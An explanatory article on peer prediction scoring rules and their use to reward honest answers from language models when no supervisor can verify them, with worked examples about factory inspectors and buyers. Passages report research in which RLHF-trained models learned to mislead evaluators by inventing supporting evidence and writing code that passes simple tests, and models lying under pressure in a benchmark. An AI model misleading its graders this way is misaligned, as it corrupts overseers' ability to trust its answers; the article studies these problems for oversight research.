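# Peer prediction for AI systems, and whether it rewards honesty or agreement with an honest majority

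## Scoring answers when nobody has the answer key

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers that the scorer cannot check. Several participants, people or AI models, answer the same question, and each one's score depends on how much its answer helps predict the others' answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the name and the first full scheme in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, seeking honest reviews of products, papers and grant proposals. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, to reward honest answers when no supervisor can tell which answers are true.

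### The supervision problem

A language model first learns from a large body of text. Its developers then usually train it further with rewards. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can often grade code or arithmetic. For most other tasks, developers rely on human graders, or on a second model that imitates human grades, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

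This works as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the study of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce its reasoning. Such a grader will make mistakes, and some will do more harm than others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward, whereas endorsing a wrong one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. Over many rounds of training, the model can drift towards whichever wrong answers win approval.

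Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this drift in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 evaluators to judge a model's answers about long reading passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge its computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators saw work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one of the two rewards; the corresponding rise for programs was 18.3 points. The model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. The models were small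 and are now old, and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current system misleads a careful expert. But the reward was an ordinary one, and nobody had set out to train a misleading model.

Replacing the human with a model does not remove the difficulty. In *LLM-as-a-judge*, one language model grades another's answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make incorrect answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Elasky and colleagues added a critic, a third model that argues for or against the proposed answer before the judge decides. In three of their five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge (Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, for instance), the critic cut the rate at which the judge endorsed wrong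 answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to accept the critic's claims without checking them. So a critic helps when it supplies information that the judge lacks but can verify, and this is hard to achieve on the hardest questions.

An answer key can be wrong, and the person answering may know more than the person who wrote it. Qiu and colleagues open their slides on the method with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does the small circle turn? The correct answer is 4, because its centre travels along a circle of radius 4, though the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, the American college entrance test, and its setter got it wrong.

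### Comparing a report with other reports

Miller and colleagues started with websites where buyers rate sellers and readers rate books. Rewarding honesty is fairly easy if an objective outcome turns up later, as when a weather forecast can be compared with the weather. Often no such outcome exists, as with the "quality" of a film. Sometimes only the product's owner sees it, or it arrives too late to motivate anyone. The outcome may also depend on the report itself, as when a member of an admissions committee vetoes a candidate and so makes her own low rating come true. One could hire a second group to grade the raters, and the news site Slashdot let its users rate the ratings. Miller and colleagues objected that the second group would also need a reason to report honestly, and the same objection applies to using one AI model to judge another.

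They looked instead to the other raters. Suppose that a product has some true quality, which nobody observes directly, and that each buyer gets an imperfect impression of it. The impressions have a common cause, so one buyer's honest impression carries news about what the next buyer will find. An invented report carries less. The scheme puts this to work in a few steps:

- A rater reports her impression to a central scorer.
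- The scorer uses the report to update the probabilities of each possible report from another buyer, the *reference rater*.
- The reference rater's report comes in.
- The first rater's payment depends on how probable the updated forecast had made that report.

The rater doesn't make any predictions or calculations herself. She also isn't rewarded for matching the reference rater's answer, which would be a different and worse scheme.

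Peer prediction depends on a statistical connection between raters' impressions, so it needs several participants who can see the same world, each a little differently. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on economic theory that looks back at the 2005 result, notes that if a rater's impression has no statistical bearing on the report used to score her, always filing the same report does at least as well as honesty.

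### Honest, correct, informative, deceptive

A "truthful answer" can mean a sincere answer or an accurate one, so this section uses more specific terms. An answer is *honest* if it reports what the participant takes to be the answer, and *deceptive* if it reports something else. It is *correct* if it matches the facts. In peer prediction, an answer is *informative* if learning it changes the probabilities of what others will answer.

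A student who believes the rolling circle makes 3 rotations and writes that down has made an honest mistake. Her answer is still informative for peer prediction, because it gives a fair idea of what many other students will write. Suppose another student also believes the answer is 3 but tells a rival "4" to spoil the rival's test. He is lying, even though 4 is the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* therefore calls the dictionary definition, which requires a lie to be false, too narrow. It says the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made to get someone else to believe it.

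A third student doesn't know the answer and says "I don't know", which is honest but gives the listener almost no information. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so the test grades informativeness separately. An answer can also be relevant but false. The instructions to human raters in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) give the example of a model that is asked what happens if you smash a mirror and replies "7 years of bad luck". *TruthfulQA* accepts "I don't know" even from a model that in some sense knows the answer. By the definition used here, such a model would be deceptive, since its report differs from what it takes the answer to be.

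Language models may not have beliefs, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. The benchmark then puts the model under pressure, for example by requesting a misleading press statement, and counts a lie when the model's statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These models have since been replaced, but the results are enough to show that accuracy is not a measure of honesty.

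### Why it pays to state one's real probability

Payment in peer prediction depends on a probability, and some payment rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and her pay equals the probability she announced for the weather that occurs. She expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if she announces 70%, but 0.70 if she announces 100%, so she will announce 100%.

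The *logarithmic scoring rule* instead gives her a score equal to the logarithm of that probability. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so every score is a penalty and the best possible score is zero. Announcing 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.61. Announcing 90% gives −0.76, because she scores a little better if it rains but much worse if it doesn't. Announcing 50% gives −0.69, and announcing 100% risks an infinite penalty if it stays dry. In general, someone whose real probability is *q* and who announces *p* expects *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting the derivative to zero gives *p* = *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the forecaster maximizes her expected score only by announcing her real probabilities. Other rules also have this property,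 but the logarithmic rule is in everyday use; the forecasting site Metaculus scores its users with it, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

Peer prediction uses each person's report to forecast someone else's, then applies the rule to that forecast. A worked example in the 2004 draft of Miller and colleagues' article has two kinds of product, good and bad, equally common. A buyer gets a high impression of a good product 85% of the time and of a bad one 45% of the time, so 65% of all impressions are high. If a buyer's own impression is low, the chance that the next buyer's is high is 54%. If she reports "low", the scorer also calculates 54%, and her expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If she reports "high", the scorer calculates a 71% chance that the next report will be high, which she has reason to think is too much, and her expected score falls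 to −0.75. She does better by reporting "low" even though the next buyer is more likely than not to report "high".

### What the guarantee is conditional on

That calculation assumed that the next buyer reports honestly. Game theory handles such assumptions with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each participant also has some private information, such as an impression of a product, and judges what is best by its expected payoff given that information. A mechanism is *incentive compatible*, in the sense used here, if honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Miller and colleagues prove that their scheme meets this condition. If the reference rater is honest, her report matches her impression. Because the scoring rule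 is strictly proper, the first rater's expected score is then highest when the scorer assigns the same probabilities to that impression as she does, and an honest report leads the scorer to those probabilities.

The proof assumes that the rater and the scorer start from the same probabilities, called the *common prior*. A rater who thinks the scorer's starting figures are off may alter her report to correct them. The proof also doesn't rule out other equilibria. If every buyer in the example reported "high" regardless of impression, each would score ln 0.71, or −0.34, every time, compared with an average of −0.63 under honesty, and none could gain by switching to the truth alone. *Theorist Toolbox* lists this as a known weakness of the 2005 method, and later designs are meant to fix it.

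### Mutual information, and the question

A raw logarithmic score depends both on how predictable the reference rater already was and on how much the report helped. Subtracting the score that the scorer would have earned without the report leaves the gain from the report. When everyone is honest and the probabilities are right, the average gain is the *mutual information* between the two reports X and Y, which is the average of log P(Y given X) − log P(Y). In the product example it is only about 0.015, because knowing one buyer's impression helps only a little in predicting the next one's. An honest "low", the rarer report, gains about 0.03 on average, and an honest "high" gains less than 0.01.

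Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. This holds even when one party knows more. Suppose one person sees the number rolled on a fair die and another learns only whether it is odd or even. The first person can name the parity with certainty, so their probability of being right rises from 1/2 to 1. The second can't be sure of the number, but their probability of guessing it rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Both probabilities double, so the gain is ln 2 in each direction.

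*Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) uses mutual information to explain why peer prediction should favour the truth. Suppose each of several hospitals is paid the mutual information between its labels for a set of medical images and a peer's labels for the same images. A hospital that misreports is processing its data, which cannot add information about what the peer saw but does not necessarily lose any either. If a hospital swapped "healthy" and "ill" on every image, its mutual information with its peer would stay the same, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish honest reports from consistently inverted ones.

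The guarantee is only that honesty is rewarded when the other participants are honest, and with AI models their honesty is in doubt. Honest answers to a question tend to be similar because they reflect the same facts, so when most participants are honest, an answer that resembles most of the others will usually help to predict them. A score could favour honest participants for this reason alone, and it would then work against them once deceivers outnumbered them. Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results and concede that, if true, it would greatly reduce the method's value. The buyer with the low impression is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since she earned more by reporting what most buyers did not see. But the other buyers were honest, so her case does not show whether the score rewards honesty itself or resemblance to participants who happen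 to be mostly honest.

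## Paying for agreement and paying for information

The simplest way to score answers without an answer key is to ask two people the same question and pay them when their answers match. This rule is called *output agreement*. It needs no forecasts or prior probabilities, and it is easy to understand. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) uses the ESP game as its main example. In the game, two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score whenever both have typed the same word. The game produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

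But when a player recognises a woodcock, her partner may not know the name, so "bird" is more likely to score. She types "bird", and the more useful label is lost.

### An inspector who sees a fault

Suppose that 90% of a factory's products are good, and that an inspector's impression of a product, good or bad, is right 80% of the time. Two inspectors examine each product separately, and each earns 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't. One of them examines a product and thinks it is bad.

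Out of every 100 products, 10 are bad. One inspector will see "bad" on 8 of those and on 18 of the 90 good ones, so when she sees "bad", the product is bad in only 8 cases out of 26, or about 31%. The other inspector sees "bad" with probability 0.8 if the product is bad and 0.2 if it is good, so the chance that he also sees "bad" is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.385. If he reports honestly, she can expect 0.385 for truthfully reporting "bad" and 0.615 for falsely reporting "good", which is 60% more.

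Her colleague is honest, and every other inspector in the factory could be too. She still loses money by being honest, because output agreement pays her for matching the majority opinion and most of the others will have seen something else.

Under output agreement, someone who has seen *x* and reports *y* expects to earn the probability that a peer reports *y*, given *x*. Honesty is therefore the best reply to honest peers only if each person's own impression is also the one she thinks her peer is most likely to have. *Peer Truth Serum*, a 2017 paper on crowdsourcing, calls this the self-dominating condition. Where it holds, output agreement has an advantage over the 2005 scheme of Miller and colleagues, because the participants can start from different probabilities and the scorer needn't know any of them. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) says more loosely that the rule can elicit truthful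 answers when most of the crowd holds the correct one. The condition fails when a few people have noticed something that the rest have probably missed, which is often when their reports would be most valuable.

The other inspector can do the same arithmetic, so he will also say "good" when he sees "bad", and soon every product passes. Each inspector then earns 1 per product, compared with an average of 0.68 when both are honest.

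### What matching does elicit

According to Waggoner and Chen, output agreement elicits common knowledge rather than honest impressions. Common knowledge is what both players know, both know the other knows, and so on without end. They prove that output agreement always has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer their common knowledge supports, and in which either would lose by switching.

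Paying two players to agree doesn't ensure honest answers, even when both know the right answer. One of Waggoner and Chen's examples has three possible situations, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is A in the first situation and B in the second and third. Amanda can recognise the first situation but can't tell the second from the third. Ben can recognise the third but can't tell the first from the second. Each player earns 1 if their answers match.

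If Ben is honest, he says B in the third situation. He can't tell the first situation from the second, but the first is a little more likely, so he says A in both. When Amanda sees that the first situation has not occurred, she knows that the answer is B. But the second situation is more likely than the third (58% to 42%), and in the second Ben will say A, so she says A. Ben can foresee this, so he says A too, even in the third situation. They therefore always say A, although B is right 60% of the time. In the third situation both of them are certain that the answer is B, but Amanda doesn't know that Ben knows it.

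The inspectors have even less in common. Neither can be sure what the other saw, so they share only the knowledge that 90% of products are good. This supports the answer "good" for every product.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no scheme without outside verification can guarantee anything better than common knowledge for every possible relation between the participants' information. A designer who wants private impressions has to assume something about that relation, and each repair described below does so. Schemes without outside verification also almost unavoidably have equilibria in which the reports contain no information. For example, everyone can agree beforehand to give one fixed answer, whatever they see. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that this earns everyone the maximum under output agreement. The 2005 scheme shares this weakness, as the buyers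 who all reported "high" showed. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett observe in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) that honesty is typically not that scheme's best-paid equilibrium.

### Whether people find the empty answer

Miller and colleagues hoped that people would settle on honesty anyway, because they have little chance to communicate or because they prefer to tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

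The workers played children collecting sweets on Halloween. The group visits one of two houses, each equally likely. At one house 20% of the sweets are M&M's and the rest are gummy bears; at the other, 70% are M&M's. Each child privately receives one sweet. A clown then asks each child which sweet they got and pays them based on all the children's claims. The workers knew all the proportions and could claim either sweet. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Each worker earned $1 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

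One version used output agreement, paying each player $1.50 for matching a randomly chosen player and $0.10 otherwise. Someone with M&M's had a 59% chance that a partner had them too, and for gummy bears the figure was 66%. Unlike the factory inspectors, these players therefore had no reason to lie if their partners were honest. This honest equilibrium was worth about $0.98 a round, but players would each earn $1.50 a round if they all claimed the same sweet every time. The other versions used different rewards, and one paid each player a fixed amount.

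| Payment rule | Reward per round if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, 3 players | $0.91 | $1.50 for "M&M's", $1.20 for "gummy bears" | About 46% of games ended with all claiming "M&M's"; 5% or fewer ended honest |
| Output agreement, 3 players | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% ended with all claiming "gummy bears"; under 4% ended honest |
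| Peer prediction with no stable uniform claim, 4 players | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% settled on three players against one; none ended honest |
| Peer prediction with low pay for uniform claims, 4 players | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% ended with all claiming "M&M's"; none ended honest |
| Fixed payment, 1 player | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under output agreement, about a third of the players began honestly. Nearly all of those who later gave up honesty switched to claiming "gummy bears", which paid no more than "M&M's" but was the more common sweet. Some explained in the exit survey that they had noticed this and deliberately coordinated on it. In the two four-player versions, Gao and colleagues had removed the attraction of the uniform claim, and players largely stopped coordinating on it, but they didn't become honest. In the version with no stable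 uniform claim, more than half used a strategy close to random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded.

The experiment shows that people can find an uninformative equilibrium without talking. It is weaker evidence that peer prediction makes people less honest than fixed pay does, because the players on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims. Nobody had to work to find out which sweet they had, so the experiment left out one of the main reasons for paying by results. The groups also stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, which gave them time to learn a common habit. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) mentions another study of people in which empty answers did not seem to be a problem. That study offered many possible answers, which makes it harder for people to settle on the same one.

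### Subtracting the agreement to be expected anyway

Two inspectors who always say "good" will agree about every product. They will also agree if one is looking at a kettle and the other at a toaster. Honest inspectors agree more often about the same product than about different ones, because only then are they responding to the same facts. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule for questions with two possible answers. In its simplest form it works like this:

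- Each inspector examines several products, at least one of which both of them examine.
- On a shared product, each earns a bonus of 1 if their reports match.
- The scorer then takes one inspector's report on a second product and the other's report on a third, and subtracts 1 if those match.
- The inspectors don't know in advance which products will count towards the bonus and which towards the penalty.

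If both always say "good", they earn the bonus and pay the penalty every time, so their total is zero. Tossing a coin also earns zero on average, whatever the coin's bias. Honest inspectors in the factory give matching reports 68% of the time on the same product and 61.5% of the time on different products, so they earn about 0.065 on average.

Under this rule, the inspector who has seen "bad" now earns more by reporting it, even though she still expects most people to disagree with her. Over a series of products, each of her reports counts once towards a bonus, if it matches her honest colleague's report on the same product, and once towards a penalty, if it matches his report on a different product. A report of "bad" has a 0.385 chance of earning the bonus and a 0.26 chance of incurring the penalty, since he says "bad" about 26% of products. The honest report is worth the difference, about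 0.125. Saying "good" would earn the bonus more often, with probability 0.615, but it would incur the penalty with probability 0.74, so the lie is worth −0.125.

The incentive can be small. If a share *g* of products is good and each inspector is right with probability *p*, the average payment for honesty is 2(2*p* − 1)²*g*(1 − *g*). This falls to zero as the inspectors' accuracy approaches chance or as bad products become rare. When *p* is 0.8, raising the share of good products from 90% to 99% cuts the average payment from 0.065 to about 0.007. A designer can multiply all payments by a large constant, but this also increases the random variation in payments between matches.

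Dasgupta and Ghosh wanted people to put effort into their judgements and report them honestly. They assume that a worker who makes an effort is right more than half the time, and that workers can't tell the tasks apart before starting. Under those conditions, and with a suitable assignment of tasks, making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. One other equilibrium pays the same. In it, everybody works hard and then reports the opposite of what they found. In a footnote, Dasgupta and Ghosh call this unnatural, risky and unlikely to arise in practice. That is reasonable for strangers judging pictures on a website, because they would all have to arrive at the same odd plan.

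### Answers that resemble each other

Subtracting chance agreement can again give people a reason to misreport when there are more than two possible answers. In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, people label animals in photographs. Someone who sees an ape can expect others to say "ape", but can also expect more of them than usual to say "monkey".

Suppose that half of the photographs show leopards, a quarter show apes and a quarter show monkeys. Labellers always recognise a leopard but mistake apes for monkeys, and monkeys for apes, 40% of the time. Two honest labellers agree about the same photograph 76% of the time and about different photographs 37.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.385. If both call every ape a monkey, they always agree about the same photograph and agree about different ones half the time. They then earn 0.5, even though their reports leave out what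 they can tell about which animals are apes and which are monkeys.

Shnayder and colleagues fix this with a rule called *correlated agreement*. Two answers count as a match, for both the bonus and the penalty, if two people give that pair about the same item more often than they would by chance. This is the case when P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*) > 0, where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that one person sees *i* and the other sees *j*. "Ape" and "monkey" now match each other, so honest labellers earn 0.5 as well and gain nothing by blurring their labels.

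No combination of strategies earns more than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the evidence earns strictly less. This guarantee requires only two participants, three tasks, and a designer who knows which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If the designer doesn't know, the scorer can estimate the pairs from one half of the tasks and score the other half with them, but the guarantee is then approximate and requires many tasks.

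Similar answers are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Simple subtraction is safe only if seeing one grade makes every other grade less likely for the next marker. This was true of about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of the questions with more. A marker who would give 2 out of 5 usually has reason to expect a 3 from another marker.

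Correlated agreement can remove the reward for lying but still fail to reward precision. In the photograph example, a labeller who says "monkey" for both animals earns exactly as much as one who tries to tell them apart. For about half of the course questions, two or more grades were interchangeable in this way. Shnayder and colleagues also construct cases where no rule of this general type can make honesty strictly better than every alternative.

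### Asking people what others will say

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and correlated agreement both need several similar tasks, so neither can score a single question on its own. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes asking the participants themselves as the other main way to do without prior knowledge of how people's impressions are related. Drazen Prelec introduced this approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person answers a single question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other part, the information score, is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, so it is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted.

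This works because people's own impressions affect their predictions. In the factory, an inspector who has seen "bad" expects 38.5% of a large group to say "bad", while one who has seen "good" expects 21.6%. An inspector with the rarer impression should therefore think that her colleagues, on average, underestimate how many people share it.

If the product is bad, 80% of honest inspectors will say "bad", while the average prediction is about 34%, so "bad" gets an information score of 0.85. If the product is good, 20% will say "bad", while the average prediction is about 24%, so the score is −0.19. Our inspector thinks there is a 31% chance that the product is bad, so she expects to score about 0.13 by reporting "bad". If she reports "good", she scores −1.17 if the product is bad and 0.07 if it is good, so she expects −0.31. As with subtracted agreement, she earns more by giving the answer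 that she thinks most others won't give.

According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium of the Bayesian Truth Serum, but the proof requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit. A later variant works for small groups but loses that property, and giving a fixed answer can again earn the maximum. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that ordinary users will want to make the predictions the method requires, or be good at making them. There is some evidence that the method can affect people's answers. Gao and colleagues report that psychologists in an anonymous survey admitted to more questionable research practices under the truth serum than in a control group.

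*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to pay for one. Its rule, now known as *surprisingly popular*, selects the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share, even if most people chose something else.

Suppose the fault in the factory's bad products is now hard to see. Each inspector notices it in only 40% of bad products and thinks they see it in 10% of good ones. As before, 90% of products are good. When a product is bad, 60% of inspectors still say "good", so a majority vote will pass nearly every bad product, even with many inspectors. But the inspectors predict on average that only about 15% will say "bad", and 40% do, so "bad" is surprisingly popular and the rule correctly chooses it. When the product is good, they predict about 13% and only 10% say "bad", so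 the rule chooses "good".

Adding voters doesn't correct the majority vote in this example, but the surprisingly popular rule becomes reliable as the group grows. According to Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating “Cheap Signals” in Peer Review without a Prior*, the rule requires a question with an objective answer, a large group, and that each person's impression be positively related to the answer. People's predictions must also properly reflect what they have seen. If the inspectors predicted on average that 50% would report the fault, the 40% who do would be fewer than predicted, and the rule would pass the bad product.

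### Paid to dissent, as long as the others are honest

An honest dissenter can therefore earn more by dissenting, as the buyer with the low impression did under the 2005 scheme. The inspector who saw "bad" loses money under output agreement but gains money under the later rules, although the facts and her colleagues are the same in each case.

The later rules still reward whatever the reports have in common, even if it isn't what the designer asked about. Suppose that half of the products arrive in dented boxes and that every inspector reports "bad" for a dented box and "good" for an undamaged one. Their reports always match on the same product and match half the time on different products, so under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule they earn 0.5, compared with 0.065 for honest inspection. Dasgupta and Ghosh exclude this case from their proof by assuming that inspectors have nothing in common except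 the product's true quality. Lu and Kong describe a less deliberate version in academic peer review, where a long proof may impress the reviewers whether or not the paper is good.

The theory also assumes that participants care only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude cases such as a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. Such a reviewer would report honestly only if the payment outweighed the benefit of lying.

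The inspector's reward for dissent depends on her colleagues' honesty. Suppose they all report the opposite of what they see, while she reports honestly. When she says "bad", her report matches a colleague's report on the same product with probability 0.615, but matches his reports on other products with probability 0.74. Her honest report, which was worth 0.125 when her colleagues were honest, is now worth −0.125. Saying "good" instead would earn her 0.125, so the same rule now rewards her for lying.

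*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows that a scorer who sees only the reports can't distinguish a group that always answers honestly from one that reverses every answer. For questions with two possible answers, the scorer only needs to know which answer is right more often across all the tasks, and must learn this from outside the reports. For example, a factory owner who knows that most products are good would expect honest inspectors to say "good" 74% of the time, and would notice if they said it only 26% of the time.

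## The predictability score and its guarantee

Peer prediction requires some way to tell how one person's answer relates to another's. In Miller and colleagues' method, the scorer knew this from the start. Later designers estimated it from many similar tasks or asked the participants for forecasts. In a January 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qiu and colleagues instead use a language model that reads one participant's answer and then predicts another's.

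### Separating the answers from the predictions

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues begin with two reasoners who each answer a question and predict the other's answer. A student who knows that the rolling circle turns 4 times can often guess that others will say 3, but a student who believes it turns 3 times has little reason to expect anyone to say 4. The student who predicts better is therefore probably better informed, and the scorer can identify that student without knowing any geometry.

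But either participant can lie. If each earns more for predicting the other and for being hard to predict, each does best by predicting sincerely and answering at random. Qiu and colleagues instead ask the participants only for answers and have a third party make the predictions. A participant's reward depends on how much its answer helps the third party, so the participant can no longer combine a sincere prediction with an insincere answer.

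Schoenebeck and Yu had designed such a mechanism for people in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (2023). Their example is three friends who have watched a political debate and formed opinions on who won. One friend, the *expert*, forecasts what another, the *target*, will say. The expert then hears the opinion of the third friend, the *source*, and makes a new forecast. The source's payment rises with the accuracy of the new forecast. The target's payment doesn't depend on what he says, but the mechanism assigns the source and target roles at random, so both friends have a reason to be honest. Only the friends, not the scorer, need to know how their opinions are related.

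### The scoring loop

Qiu and colleagues keep the three roles, but their experts are separate models that don't answer the question themselves. For each question, the algorithm works like this:

- Every participant writes an answer.
- The algorithm picks a source, a target and an expert.
- The expert gives the probability of the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once with it.
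- The source's score rises by the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
- The algorithm repeats this for every combination of source, target and expert.

In symbols, each comparison adds the following amount to the source's score, where the vertical bar means "given":

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

A positive amount means the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. With *n* participants and *m* experts, there are *n*²*m* comparisons per question, and a participant's final score is the average of its scores as a source. Participants earn nothing as targets, but they don't know which role an answer will play.

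The expert's own reward is log P(target's answer | source's answer) + log P(target's answer). Both terms are logarithmic scores, so the expert maximizes its expected reward by giving its real probability both times. Qiu and colleagues didn't need this reward in their experiments. They argue that small models make good enough experts and tend not to deceive, and they reserve the reward for when even small models can't be trusted.

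The scores rank the answers to a question. Qiu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then use a standard technique called direct preference optimization to train the model to be more likely to produce the higher-scoring answer.

### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Qiu and colleagues therefore use these probabilities rather than asking the expert to state a number. They force the expert to produce the target's exact answer, token by token, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to those tokens.

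The expert first reads a prompt about two students, Alice (the source) and Bob (the target), who answer questions without seeing each other's work. The prompt gives three randomly chosen past questions with both students' answers, then the new question, Alice's answer to it, and a space for Bob's. For the probability without the source, the prompt mentions only Bob and gives three past questions with his answers, then the new question and a space for his answer. Neither prompt includes an answer key.

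The expert can learn the participants' habits from the past questions. If Bob often makes arithmetic mistakes, or Alice usually contradicts him, the expert can account for that. The past questions also confound the measurement slightly, because Alice's past answers appear in only one of the two prompts. Some of the change in probability may therefore come from those answers rather than from her answer to the new question.

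The expert has to predict Bob's full text, including his reasoning, up to a limit of 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). Most of those words are reasoning, so the reasoning dominates the score, as Qiu and colleagues note. Predicting the full text lets them score a proof or an essay, where a majority vote would have no matching answers to count. The score depends on Bob's wording as well as his conclusion.

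### The inspector's score

Qiu and colleagues don't give a numerical example, but their formula is easy to apply to the factory inspectors. As before, 90% of products are good and each inspector is right 80% of the time. Before hearing from the source, an expert who knows these figures but never sees a product gives the target a 26% chance of saying "bad".

| Source's report | Target's report | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Source's score |
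|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | "bad" | 26% | 38.5% | +0.392 |
| "bad" | "good" | 74% | 61.5% | −0.184 |
| "good" | "bad" | 26% | 21.6% | −0.184 |
| "good" | "good" | 74% | 78.4% | +0.057 |

An inspector who has seen "bad" knows that an honest target has a 38.5% chance of saying "bad" too. If she reports "bad", her expected score is 0.385 × 0.392 − 0.615 × 0.184, or about +0.037. If she reports "good", it is 0.615 × 0.057 − 0.385 × 0.184, or about −0.036. Lying would match the target's report more often, but the expert already expected "good", so reporting "good" gains her only 0.057 when the target says "good" and loses her 0.184 when the target says "bad".

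An inspector who has seen "good" expects about +0.005 from honesty and −0.060 from lying. Her honest report earns less than an honest report of "bad" because it gives the expert less information.

The algorithm as printed would spoil this result, because its loops pair each participant with itself as well as with the others. An expert who has seen an answer can predict that same answer with certainty, so the source scores −log P(its own answer), which is 1.35 for "bad" and 0.30 for "good". An inspector who had seen "good" would gain 1.05 from this comparison by saying "bad", and would lose only 0.065 in each comparison with a colleague. She would need at least 17 honest colleagues before honesty gave her a higher score. Qiu and colleagues' proofs and a second version of the algorithm in their appendix leave out these self-comparisons, and anyone using the method should too.

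### Why honesty is an equilibrium

Since inspectors see "bad" 26% of the time, honest reporting earns an average of 0.26 × 0.037 + 0.74 × 0.005, or about 0.0135. This average equals the mutual information between two inspectors' reports, an identity that Schoenebeck and Yu also use.

In Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues, each participant has a private answer, which it can report truthfully or change. All participants and experts share a common prior over these private answers. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff.

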